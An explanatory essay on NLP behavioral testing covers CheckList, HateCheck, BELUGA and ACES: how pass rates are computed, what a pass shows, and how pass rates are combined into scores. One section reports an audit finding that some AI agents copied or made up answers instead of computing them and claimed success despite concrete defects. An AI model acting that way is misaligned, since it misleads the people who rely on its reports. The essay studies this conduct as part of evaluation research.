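# What Behavioral Test Pass Rates Show, and Whether They Should Be Combined into a Score

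## How behavioral tests work and how a pass rate is calculated

A behavioral test suite is a set of inputs for a language model, each with a known correct behavior, grouped by the skill they test. Testers run the model on these inputs and count how often its output matches the correct behavior, without examining its training data or inner workings. The pass rate is the share of matches within a group, and the failure rate is one minus the pass rate. Software engineers call testing a program without examining its internals black-box testing, and they used it on ordinary programs long before it became popular in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language.

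Behavioral test suites have found many faults in models that looked finished. It is less clear what a good result shows, since a suite may test some skills heavily and others hardly at all. It is also unclear whether to combine dozens of pass rates into a single score.

### Why held-out accuracy was not enough

The usual way to evaluate an NLP model is to train it on part of a dataset and measure its held-out accuracy, the share of the remaining examples it gets right. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) objected that the held-out examples carry the same biases as the training data because they come from the same source, so a shortcut the model learned in training still works on the test. They also objected that a single percentage gives developers little idea of where the model fails or what to fix.

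For example, hate speech detectors trained on the common datasets tend to treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of hate, and this can earn them misleadingly high scores on held-out posts from the same datasets. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) tests for this error with simple sentences such as "I love immigrants." One detector built on Google's language model BERT classified only 21.7% of these friendly sentences correctly.

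### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed CheckList, which arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, a broad skill that most language tasks need. They suggested that users start with ten capabilities and add others that matter for their own task. The ten are vocabulary, taxonomy (synonyms and antonyms), robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities such as people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (whom a pronoun refers to), semantic roles (who did what to whom), and logic.

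Each column is a type of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of short, simple inputs with known answers, modeled on the unit tests that programmers write for small pieces of code. For example, a sentiment model, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral, might be given "I didn't love the food," for which the correct answer is negative.

An invariance test checks whether a model's prediction stays the same when the tester changes a detail that shouldn't affect it, such as replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" in a tweet thanking an airline for a flight. The tester doesn't need to know the correct label. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1, so a borderline prediction could change labels without failing. A model can also pass by being consistently wrong, so one that labels every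 tweet positive passes every invariance test.

A directional expectation test changes the text in a way that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. The model fails only if its sentiment score moves in the wrong direction by more than 0.1.

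Invariance and directional tests compare one prediction with another, so testers can run them on unlabeled text. Ribeiro and colleagues ran them on real tweets to airlines. In their user study, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

### From a template to a pass rate

Writing hundreds of test sentences by hand is slow, so testers write templates. A template is a sentence with blanks, plus a word list for each blank. One example from *Beyond Accuracy* is "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}." Suppose the lists are short:

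- NEGATION: didn't, can't say I
- POS_VERB: love, like
- THING: food, flight, service

Software fills the blanks with every possible combination, which mathematicians call a Cartesian product. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and the expected label for all of them is negative. Now suppose a model returns these labels (the outputs are invented):

| Start of the sentence | … the food. | … the flight. | … the service. |
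|---|---|---|---|
| I didn't love | negative | negative | negative |
| I didn't like | negative | negative | negative |
| I can't say I love | positive | positive | positive |
| I can't say I like | positive | neutral | negative |

The model gets 7 of the 12 right. Its pass rate is 7/12, or 58.3%, and its failure rate is 41.7%. All five failures involve "can't say I". The same model would have scored 100% if the list had contained only "didn't". Ribeiro and colleagues favor varied word lists because a model may handle some forms of negation and not others.

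Lists of ten negations, twenty verbs and thirty nouns can be combined into 6,000 sentences. CheckList users can have a language model suggest words for the lists and then sort the suggestions by hand. For "I really ___ the flight", the suggestions included "enjoyed", "loved" and "regret", which does not belong in a list of positive verbs. The slides for Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues' talk on *Beyond Accuracy* show 500 cases for a typical sentiment test.

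Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, write the calculation in a form that covers all three types of test. A test case consists of a list of inputs, X, and an expectation function, b. For a minimum functionality test X holds a single input. For the other types it holds the original text and one or more altered versions. The function b takes the model's predictions for everything in X and returns 1 if they are as expected and 0 if they are not. For a group of n test cases,

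pass rate = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ) / n

where b₁ is the result for the first case, b₂ for the next, and so on. In a minimum functionality test, b is 1 when the prediction equals the known label. In an invariance test, b is 1 only when every altered version gets the same label as the original, so a tweet that survives nine changes of city and trips on the tenth is one failed case. Directional tests work the same way: every altered version has to satisfy the comparison. These definitions contain no 0.1 margin, and a model can fail cases under them that it would have passed under the 2020 rules.

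The denominator can also shrink. In *CheckList*, the software released by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), an expectation function can mark a test as not applicable to an example, and the program then leaves that example out of the count.

The function b is harder to build when a model writes free text instead of choosing a label. Avramidis, Macketanz and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-grained linguistic evaluation for state-of-the-art Machine Translation*, tested 11 German-to-English translation systems on about 5,500 items. One item is a German sentence meaning "Why did the dinosaurs die out?" A translation with "die out" or "become extinct" passes, and one with only "die" fails. Pattern-matching rules graded about nine tenths of the outputs, and a human annotator spent about 45 hours on the rest.

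Calculating a pass rate this way assumes that the expected answers are right, and sometimes they are not. CheckList includes a suite for models that decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that one group of its cases treated "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, so a model that told them apart would have failed. Röttger and colleagues took more precautions with HateCheck. Five annotators judged each of 3,901 draft cases. Because 22 cases drew too much disagreement, the team removed them and all others made from the same templates, 173 in total.

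### Capabilities, functionalities and test cases

HateCheck also supplied the hierarchy that Luz de Araujo and Roth use for all such suites. The top level consists of capabilities, which Röttger and colleagues call functionality classes. A capability contains several functionalities, each a single narrow behavior, and a functionality contains test cases. For example, negation is a capability, "A negated positive statement is negative" is a functionality within it, and "I didn't love the food" is a test case. HateCheck has 11 capabilities, 29 functionalities and, after the removals, 3,728 test cases.

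Testers usually report a separate pass rate for each functionality, and HateCheck's results on negation are a good reason to do so. The BERT-based detector mentioned above recognized 85.0% of hateful sentences that negate something positive, such as "[group] lives do not matter." It correctly classified as non-hateful only 12.8% of harmless sentences that negate something hateful, such as "No [group] deserves to die." A single pass rate for negation would be near 50% and wouldn't show that the detector did well on the first kind of sentence and poorly on the second.

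A test case either passes or fails, but whether a whole functionality passes depends on what failure rate someone decides is too high. Ribeiro and colleagues concede in their slides that this decision can be subjective and may vary from case to case; a tester might, for instance, forgive failures that occur only on rare words.

### Two ways to average

An aggregate score combines several pass rates into one number. A micro-average pools all the test cases and takes the share passed, so large groups dominate. A macro-average takes the pass rate of each group and then averages those rates, so every group counts equally whatever its size. Take two invented models and a suite with only two functionalities:

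| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Negated statements (900 cases) | 810 passed (90%) | 720 passed (80%) |
| Changed names (100 cases) | 40 passed (40%) | 80 passed (80%) |
| **Micro-average** | 85% | 80% |
| **Macro-average** | 65% | 80% |

Model A leads by 5 points on the micro-average and trails by 15 on the macro-average because the last two rows average the same results differently.

The choice between a micro-average and a macro-average matters in practice because real suites are uneven. HateCheck has between 30 and 189 cases per functionality. By Luz de Araujo and Roth's count, CheckList's sentiment suite has about 68,000 minimum functionality cases, 9,000 directional cases and 8,000 invariance cases, so a micro-average would give the minimum functionality tests four fifths of the weight. Luz de Araujo and Roth instead use a macro-average, the plain mean of the functionalities'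 pass rates.

Anyone computing a macro-average also has to choose the groups. Avramidis and colleagues sort their translation items into 107 linguistic phenomena within 14 categories, and they report a macro-average at each level as well as a micro-average. Their results include a real example of the disagreement shown in the table. Between 2018 and 2019, the best system's score rose from 81.0% to 87.4% on the category macro-average but fell from 84.1% to 83.0% on the micro-average.

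### The first published grid

*Beyond Accuracy* opens with part of a grid for Google's commercial sentiment service. The numbers are failure rates, so lower is better:

| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

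The 76.4% comes from the template about food, flights and service, with longer word lists. The slides give 49.2% for a negation test labeled "easy" on the same service, which suggests that the figure depends on the sentences chosen.

These results come from classifiers far weaker than the models of 2026. Ribeiro and colleagues queried the commercial services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. Their way of reporting results is still used. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents in several languages, gives a pass rate for each combination of agent, language and capability. Each of these rates is based on 160 scenarios, and the main rates have confidence intervals.

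An agent can pass a scenario on one attempt and fail it on the next, so *OmnilingualGAIA2* reports three rates from repeated runs. On execution tasks in Spanish, Claude 4.7 Opus passed an average of 70.4% of scenarios per run, 84.4% at least once in three tries, and 54.4% all three times.

In the 2020 grid, the service's 0.0% failure rate on one named-entity test cannot mean that it handled named entities well in general. On the test one cell to the right, in the same row, it changed its verdict on about a fifth of the tweets when the testers swapped one place name for another.

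Combining the grid's results into one number is also difficult. The mean failure rate across the six filled cells is 27.2%. Averaging within each row first, so that the three capabilities count equally, raises it to 36.2%, because negation's only cell has a very high failure rate and then makes up a third of the average instead of a sixth. Neither figure reflects the three empty cells or the seven suggested capabilities missing from this part of the grid. It remains unclear what a reader can conclude from a zero, and whether the cells of such a grid can sensibly be combined.

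## The view that a pass only rules out the failure tested

On the most cautious reading, a zero failure rate means only that the model did not make one particular mistake on the sentences tested. This view treats a behavioral test suite as a tool for finding faults, and its useful results are the failures.

Several people who build test suites interpret their own results this way. Röttger and colleagues write that good performance on one of HateCheck's tests "only reveals the absence of a particular weakness" and does not necessarily show a strength that carries over to other text. They intend HateCheck to complement held-out test sets, and they say researchers would be misusing it if they overstated a model's abilities because of good results.

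SiftNinja, a commercial moderation tool, correctly labeled all 189 friendly sentences about protected groups, such as "I love immigrants," and all 126 neutral ones. The BERT-based detector got only about a fifth of each right. However, SiftNinja recognized only 7.9% of sentences like "I hate immigrants," because it labels almost everything as non-hateful. Its 315 passes show that it rarely makes the common mistake of treating the mention of a group as hate, but not that it can tell friendly sentences from hateful ones.

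Ribeiro and colleagues make the same point about fairness. The commercial sentiment services they tested always correctly rated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. They comment that this does not make the services fair, "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests." Other kinds of unfairness need other tests. Those sentences could not have exposed the bias that the researchers found in a BERT-based question-answering model. When they gave it texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor, it wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. With the roles reversed, it wrongly picked the woman 3.2% of the time.

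A test can also become too easy for newer systems. In 2020, the translation systems that Avramidis and colleagues tested averaged 97.3% on negation, the highest of their 14 categories. Because the team had designed the suite around the first neural translation systems of 2017, they cautioned that very high scores may mean only that the items can no longer expose the systems' difficulties. In the same results, scores on the German modal pluperfect (as in "she had wanted to go") ranged from 2.2% to 50.6%, and scores on its negated form were similarly low. The tense is probably to blame, but the 97.3% average doesn't mean that negated sentences now translate correctly.

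### Negative predictive power

Röttger and colleagues call this limit "negative predictive power," a term they take from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020). Doctors use a similar phrase, "negative predictive value," for the chance that a person who tests negative is healthy. In NLP the phrase means almost the reverse, that a test can show a model has faults but can't show it has none.

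A contrast set starts from an ordinary test item, such as a photograph paired with a true description of two similar-looking dogs facing each other. An expert then makes small changes that reverse the answer, such as replacing "dogs" with "cats" or "two" with "three" in the description. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets and found that models did up to 25% worse on them than on the original tests.

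A failure shows that the model's boundary between true and false is wrong, at least near that item, but the boundary may also be wrong when the model passes, since no expert can write out every possible variation. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on how well the model matches the right answers near that item. They note that ordinary test sets have the same limitation.

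They in turn cite *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019), which made the argument about datasets. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, a model must decide whether the first sentence supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers look for giveaways by training a model on the second sentence alone. If it does well, the second sentences give away answers, and the examples it gets wrong are considered hard. Feng and colleagues also gave such a model the last noun of the first sentence, a seemingly useless word. Accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, which meant the model now solved 15% of the "hard" examples using a giveaway that the original check had missed.

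Feng and colleagues also explain why adding tests cannot remove the problem. If someone could list every test a language model needs to pass, the list would amount to a set of rules for doing the task, and nobody would need to train a model.

### The argument in software testing

The idea is much older than language models. Dijkstra (1970), in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition*, wrote that program testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence." The lecture *On the reliability of programs* makes the same point with a calculation. A computer that multiplies 27-bit numbers can be given 2⁵⁴ different multiplications. At 2¹⁴ per second, trying them all once would take 2⁴⁰ seconds, or more than 30,000 years. Any sample that testers have time to run is a tiny fraction of the total and can miss whole classes of critical cases.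 Testing a language model on every input is even less feasible, because there are far more possible sentences than multiplications.

In *The Humble Programmer* (1972), Dijkstra recommended writing a proof of correctness alongside the program. Such a proof requires looking inside the program, which behavioral testing by definition doesn't do. Feng and colleagues (2019) noted that researchers had begun to prove some guarantees for neural networks, mostly about small numerical changes to the input, but that these were difficult to extend to language.

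Dijkstra also compared a failed test to a counterexample that disproves a mathematical conjecture. "This model always recognizes negated praise as negative" is a claim about every sentence that negates praise. One failure refutes it if the expected answer was right, and Dijkstra had little patience with programmers who excused a failure as a very special case. No finite number of passes proves the claim, because the model may fail on the next sentence.

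But Dijkstra wanted flawless programs, and hardly anyone expects a language model to be flawless. Developers usually want to know how often it fails. One failure is not enough to answer that question, and passes provide some evidence.

### What 500 passes establish

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of all the cases that testers could have drawn. It passes any one of them with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a run without failures would be a remarkable fluke. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

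(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 500 passes, the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/500) = 0.00597, or about 0.6%, the same as 3/500. A model that fails on 0.6% of cases would have a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 500. If it handled a million similar cases a day, it would make about 6,000 mistakes daily.

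| Passes, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 140 | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The translation suite has at least 20 test cases for most phenomena, and a HateCheck functionality commonly has 140. Perspective, a moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, passed all 140 cases like "We should get rid of [group] once and for all." That result limits its failure rate on such sentences to about 2%, but does not quite show that the weakness is absent, so HateCheck's own wording slightly overstates what a pass shows.

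Medical statisticians use the same formula when a small trial produces no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the investigators can be 90% confident that the rate with the protective treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless.

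The bound assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when hundreds come from the same template and tend to pass or fail together. It also assumes that the sentences the model classifies in use resemble those in the test. Perspective scored perfectly on threats but correctly classified only 3.8% of similar but harmless sentences like "No [group] deserves to die." HateCheck's cases are also short, averaging just under nine words, and none depends on an earlier message. The 2.1% figure applies to posts like these, but a moderator's queue contains many other kinds.

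### Two measurements of negation

Ordinary test data can make a model look much better at a skill than simple tests do. Ribeiro and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, to label sentences from movie reviews as positive or negative. In the validation data, 18% of the sentences contained some form of negation. BERT got 91.5% of these right and RoBERTa 93.9%, only about a point below their overall accuracy. Their failure rates on simple sentences written to test negation were often far higher:

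| Example | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 74.0% | 30.2% |

Both models did even worse on a fourth test, with failure rates above 95%, but that result is weak evidence about how they handle negation. The correct answer was always "neutral," and the models had learned only "positive" and "negative," so the testers had to count a prediction as neutral when the probability of "positive" fell between one third and two thirds.

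BERT's 91.5% does not show that it handles negation. A reviewer who writes "not" usually gives other clues, so a model can often reach the right label without working out what the "not" applies to. The test sentences remove most of those clues. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that isolating a behavior this way measures a capability more precisely.

The test results refute any claim that BERT handles negation in general, but they don't show how often real writers put an unrelated remark in the middle of a negation. The test sentences are about flights, while the models learned from movie reviews, so the unfamiliar subject may account for some of the failures. RoBERTa's failure rate also ranges from 2.6% to 30.2% across just three patterns. The claim that a model "handles negation" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which negated sentences matter and how common they are.

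### Whether a recorded pass is sound

A bound based on 500 passes is valid only if all 500 really were passes. If the grader missed five failures among them, the upper bound would rise from 0.6% to about 2.1%.

This is a particular worry with AI agents, which carry out long tasks, since a grader often checks only what they hand in at the end. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, audited passes on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks on which scripts compare an agent's output with an expert's. They studied five agents, based on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. On the 50 tasks that they repeated with every agent, the benchmark had recorded 84 passes. To survive the audit, a pass had to clear four checks:

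- **Re-grading:** the benchmark's own grader, run again on the saved output, still gave a full pass.
- **Traceable work:** the agent had not copied or made up an answer that the task required it to compute.
- **Honest report:** the agent's final message did not claim success in the face of a concrete defect.
- **Stability:** five new runs of the task all ended in the same band (pass, partial or fail).

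Only 19 of the 84 passes remained after the checks, or 22.6% (95% confidence interval 15.0% to 32.6%). Of the original passes, 34 failed re-grading, 31 failed the search for traceable work, 20 failed the stability check and 7 failed the check on the final message. Some failed more than one. Claude Opus 5 kept 8 of its 20 passes and Gemini 3.6 Flash kept 1 of 13, but these numbers are too small to rank the agents.

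The other 65 answers were not necessarily wrong. The audit rejected a pass if its grader could not be rerun offline, although excluding those tasks raises the surviving share only to 25.7%. An unstable pass may be a real success that the agent can't repeat reliably. Another AI model helped judge whether answers came from real work, by majority vote over three tries. Sediqin and colleagues checked by hand every verdict the model gave against two of the agents, and all held up. Re-grading and repetition alone rejected 50 of the 84 passes.

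The surviving passes are not certain either. When the team planted correct answers in runs that had looked clean, their method caught 36 of the 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of the 45 that the agent's code had written out. Like the tests it examines, the audit can discredit a pass but cannot fully confirm one.

The proportion also varies by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, 76 of 180 recorded passes (42.2%) survived. The main problem there was instability, as 68 of the 180 changed band when the agents tried again. A single recorded pass may therefore not rule out even the failure being tested.

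### Choosing between models with known faults

The practical objection to the fault-finding view is that developers have to release some model, and every candidate has faults. Luz de Araujo and Roth observe that it is not trivial to decide what to do with a suite's feedback. HateCheck's results for two BERT-based detectors, trained on different datasets, show the difficulty:

| | Hateful cases correct | Non-hateful cases correct |
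|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on the first dataset | 75.5% | 36.0% |
| Detector trained on the second dataset | 65.5% | 48.5% |

Both detectors have serious weaknesses, so asking only whether a detector has them does not help a platform choose between the two.

A defender of the fault-finding view can propose a veto on any model with a severe enough bug. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, participants rated each bug from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that no model with that bug should be in production. A developer could reject every model with a bug rated 5. This works well when some candidates have such a bug and others don't. But Röttger and colleagues found what they considered critical weaknesses in all four models they tested, so a strict veto might leave a platform with no model to use. A veto also can't help a developer choose between two models that both pass.

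Passes can help with such choices, and Kaur (2026) calculates by how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper on safety tests in which a failure is a harmful output. Suppose a model produces harmful outputs either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and it passes all of 520 independent tests. That result is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, which is very weak evidence. Passes are therefore informative when a model with the higher failure rate would probably have failed at least once.

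Kaur's calculation also shows how much questions about rates differ from Dijkstra's question about correctness. Exactly one failure in 520 tests would refute a claim that the model never fails. In the first comparison, it would still favor the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a model with the 1% rate would fail about five times on average. In the second, it would favor the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5.

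The fault-finding view is therefore right that passes cannot prove a general ability, but it goes too far if it gives them no weight in a decision. However, Kaur's method does not show which of the two hate speech detectors to choose, because the first misses less hate and the second wrongly flags fewer harmless posts. Even with larger test sets, a platform would have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

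## The view that pass rates can be combined into a useful score

A single score can settle the choice between the two hate speech detectors once the platform decides how much each kind of mistake matters. Suppose it gives the pass rate on hateful cases a weight of w and the pass rate on non-hateful cases the rest:

first detector = 75.5w + 36.0(1 − w)

second detector = 65.5w + 48.5(1 − w)

The scores are equal when w is 5/9, which means the platform gives the pass rate on hateful posts 1.25 times as much weight as the pass rate on harmless posts. The platform should choose the first detector if w is higher than that and the second if it is lower.

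The arithmetic doesn't determine what w should be. But a moderator who picks a detector by looking at the same four percentages also makes an unstated judgment about w. Readers of a long table weigh its rows in the same way, and a formula lets other people see and dispute the weights.

Tables of pass rates also get too long to read. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) tested seven models with six kinds of prompt on suites with 144 functionalities in total, which makes 6,048 pass rates. A developer comparing each new version of a model with the last has a similar problem, because some rates usually rise while others fall.

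### BELUGA's score

Luz de Araujo and Roth designed BELUGA (short for Behavioural Learning Unified Generalisation Analysis) to study what happens when developers train a model on behavioral test cases. To compare models, they combine two numbers: the macro-average of the functionalities' pass rates, called the suite average here (s), and the model's score on ordinary held-out data (e). They use the harmonic mean:

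G = 2se / (s + e)

For sentiment analysis and duplicate question detection, e is accuracy. For reading comprehension, e is exact match, the share of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer.

Luz de Araujo and Roth write that this "makes implicit importance assignments explicit." A model needs to do well on both the suite and ordinary data to get a high harmonic mean, and ordinary data counts for more than any single functionality. In a suite with 50 functionalities, going from failing every case of one functionality to passing them all adds 2 points to the suite average. If s and e are about equal, this raises G by about 1 point, the same as a 2-point gain in ordinary accuracy would. Anyone who thinks that fixing a serious fault is worth more than 2 points of accuracy can see where they disagree with the formula.

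The suite average also depends on a judgment about how finely to divide each topic. If a suite has six functionalities for negation and one for fairness, negation gets six times the weight.

### What each version of the score holds out

No suite covers every behavior that matters. The CheckList sentiment suite, for example, tests whether a model changes its verdict when "Mary" becomes "Maria", but has no such test for the names of organizations. Luz de Araujo and Roth can't measure performance on tests that don't exist, so they estimate it by leaving some of the existing tests out of training. This gives five versions of G, which differ only in the suite average:

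| Score | Test cases used in training | Test cases used for the suite average |
|---|---|---|
| G-standard | None | All functionalities |
| G-seen | Some from every functionality | Different cases from the same functionalities |
| G-func | All functionalities except one | The missing functionality |
| G-class | All capabilities except one | The missing capability |
| G-type | Two of the three test types | The missing type |

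For the last three, the researchers train once for each functionality, capability or type, leaving that one out. Every functionality therefore has a pass rate from a model that did not train on it.

G-func is more realistic than G-seen, but it can still make a model look better than it is. A model trained on one kind of negated sentence may do well on another kind because the two look alike. G-class prevents this by leaving everything to do with negation out of training. G-type shows whether, for instance, training on invariance and directional tests helps a model with minimum functionality tests.

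These scores partly answer the objection that a pass only rules out the failure tested. They estimate performance on untested behaviors, but the estimate is only as good as the assumption that those behaviors resemble the tested ones about as much as the tested ones resemble each other. The estimate also works only for models that have trained on the suite. If a model never trained on it, there is nothing to leave out, and all five versions of the score are the same. A company that buys a finished model and runs the suite on it therefore learns nothing extra from these scores.

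### Why the harmonic mean

BELUGA uses a harmonic mean so that a model can't get a high score by doing well only on suite cases, as one of its reading-comprehension results shows. A BERT model trained in the usual way had an exact match of 84.58% on ordinary questions and a G of 67.58%. After further training on only suite cases, its exact match fell to 3.82% and its G-seen was 7.33%.

Luz de Araujo and Roth show the suite average in a chart and not as a number, but the formula can be rearranged to recover it:

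s = Ge / (2e − G) = (7.33 × 3.82) / (7.64 − 7.33) ≈ 90%

The published numbers are rounded and the denominator is small, so the true average could be anywhere from about 86% to 95%. Even so, the model passed around nine tenths of the suite but could hardly answer an ordinary question. Some models trained this way had learned to give a trivial answer, such as the first word of the passage, to any ordinary question or invariance test. Adding a typo rarely changes such an answer, so the model passes the invariance test.

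The arithmetic mean of 90% and 3.82% is about 47%, which looks like the score of a mediocre model. An invented model that scored 45% on both halves would rank lower, despite answering nearly half of the ordinary questions correctly. The harmonic mean puts the invented model far ahead, at 45% against 7.33%, because the harmonic mean can never be more than twice the lower of the two numbers. In their work on instructions, Luz de Araujo and Roth say they use the harmonic mean so that a high score on one half cannot make up for a poor score on the other.

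The same property is also a drawback, because once one of G's two components has collapsed, G barely changes with the other. For this model, G-func was 7.04%, G-class 6.86% and G-type 6.60%, and the same back-calculation gives suite averages of roughly 45%, 34% and 24%. The suite average therefore fell from about 90% to 24% across the four versions, while G fell by less than a percentage point.

The harmonic mean also penalizes imbalance only between the two halves of the score. Within the suite, pass rates are combined with a plain mean, so a high pass rate on one functionality can offset a low one on another. A model that fails every case of one functionality out of 50 can still have a suite average of 98%. Anyone looking for a severe bug therefore needs the separate pass rates. Luz de Araujo and Roth report those too, because they consider detailed results one of the reasons for behavioral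 testing. They offer the average as a way to compare models, not as a replacement for the separate pass rates.

### The ACES-Score

BELUGA's suite average gives every functionality the same weight. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) instead gives more weight to worse errors. It tests translation metrics, which are programs that grade translations. Each test case has a source sentence, a reference translation, a good translation and an incorrect one, and the metric should give the good translation the higher grade. In one case, about protesters who plan to present a petition in November, the good translation has "Nov." and the incorrect one has "August".

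The suite has 36,476 cases covering 68 kinds of error in 146 language pairs. For each kind of error, Amrhein and colleagues calculate a correlation instead of a pass rate:

τ = (right − wrong) / (right + wrong)

Here "right" is the number of cases in which the metric preferred the good translation, and "wrong" is the number in which it preferred the incorrect one or gave both the same grade. Since every case is either right or wrong, the correlation is the pass rate rescaled to run from −1 to 1: τ = 2p − 1, where p is the share of cases the metric got right. A pass rate of 75% becomes 0.5, and 50% becomes 0.

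They then average the correlations within each of ten categories, multiply each average by a weight and add up the results. The ACES-Score is this weighted sum of correlations. Five categories have a weight of 5, four have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 0.1. A metric that got everything right would score 5 × 5 + 4 × 1 + 0.1 = 29.1, and one that got everything wrong would score −29.1. These are the results for the two highest-scoring metrics in 2022, KG-BERTScore and a version of Google's MetricX:

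| Category of error | Weight | KG-BERTScore | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition (extra content) | 5 | 0.790 | 0.395 |
| Omission (missing content) | 5 | 0.812 | 0.852 |
| Mistranslation | 5 | 0.447 | 0.521 |
| Overtranslation ("BMW" for "car") | 5 | 0.654 | 0.692 |
| Undertranslation ("vehicle" for "car") | 5 | 0.528 | 0.376 |
| Untranslated text | 1 | −0.456 | 0.722 |
| Translating what should stay as it is, such as a song title | 1 | 0.760 | 0.940 |
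| Real-world knowledge | 1 | 0.487 | 0.740 |
| Wrong language (Catalan for Spanish) | 1 | 0.306 | 0.521 |
| Punctuation | 0.1 | 0.255 | 0.670 |
| **ACES-Score** | | **17.28** | **17.17** |

The weights come from a scheme other researchers recommended for people grading translations, which gives 5 to a major error, 1 to a minor one and 0.1 to a punctuation error. Amrhein and colleagues had to decide which categories were major. They counted untranslated text, wrong languages and wrongly translated titles as minor because software can detect the language of a text and a human editor would easily notice these errors.

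Amrhein and colleagues gave real-world knowledge a weight of 1 for a different reason. They didn't expect the metrics of 2022 to have any such knowledge and didn't want to penalize them too severely for lacking it. This weight reflects a judgment about difficulty, whereas the others reflect how much harm an error does. The ACES-Score therefore mixes two kinds of judgment, but readers can tell them apart because Amrhein and colleagues published their reasons.

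They also warned that the weighting was "not ideal", since some kinds of error within a category may be harder to detect than others, and they advised against strong claims about the best or worst metric based on the score alone. The table supports that advice. KG-BERTScore has the higher total, but MetricX did better in eight of the ten categories. KG-BERTScore leads because of its results on additions and undertranslations, which both have a weight of 5. Its correlation of −0.456 on untranslated text means that it scored the good translation higher only about 27% of the time. Despite its higher total, it would be a poor choice for someone who needed to catch sentences that a translation system had left in the original language.

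Amrhein and colleagues recommend the score for a more modest purpose. A developer who has modified a metric can use the score to notice quickly that something has changed, and then study the categories to find out what.

### How later researchers have used these scores

Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, used the ACES-Score in much this way. They were adapting COMETKiwi, a metric that needs no reference translation, to the text that companies translate for products and software, and wanted to know whether the extra training damaged its general ability. When they trained it only on pairs of translations, one of which a human editor had corrected, its ACES-Score fell sharply. Its accuracy at picking the better translation in standard 2024 test data fell only slightly, so a developer who checked only that accuracy could have missed the damage.

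Their further analysis found a likely cause. Training had taught the metric to keep its grades within a narrow range, which was enough to put most pairs in the right order but made grades for different sentences hard to compare. The fall in the ACES-Score was large enough to show that the new version needed a closer look, though it did not reveal this cause by itself.

Tan and Monz (2025) relied on the score more heavily in *ReMedy*. They described their largest metric's score of 19.90 as a new state of the art on ACES, against 18.46 for the best earlier metric, MT-Ranker. These scores convert to weighted pass rates of about 84% and 82%. Tan and Monz print all ten category results next to the total, and MT-Ranker is ahead in four of them, including omissions (0.97 to 0.86). Their wider claim about ReMedy also rests on three years of standard translation data.

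ReMedy's best category was real-world knowledge, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with an average of 0.28 in 2022. The reason for giving that category a low weight has largely disappeared, at least for the best metrics, but the weight hasn't changed. Fixed weights make scores comparable across years, even after some of the judgments behind the weights have gone out of date.

Even with fixed weights, scores from different papers may not match. Tan and Monz list KG-BERTScore at 17.49, while Amrhein and colleagues list it at 17.28. Nearly all of this difference comes from the mistranslation category, and though small, it is larger than the gap between first and second place in 2022. Using the score to track progress therefore requires running old and new metrics on the same version of the suite.

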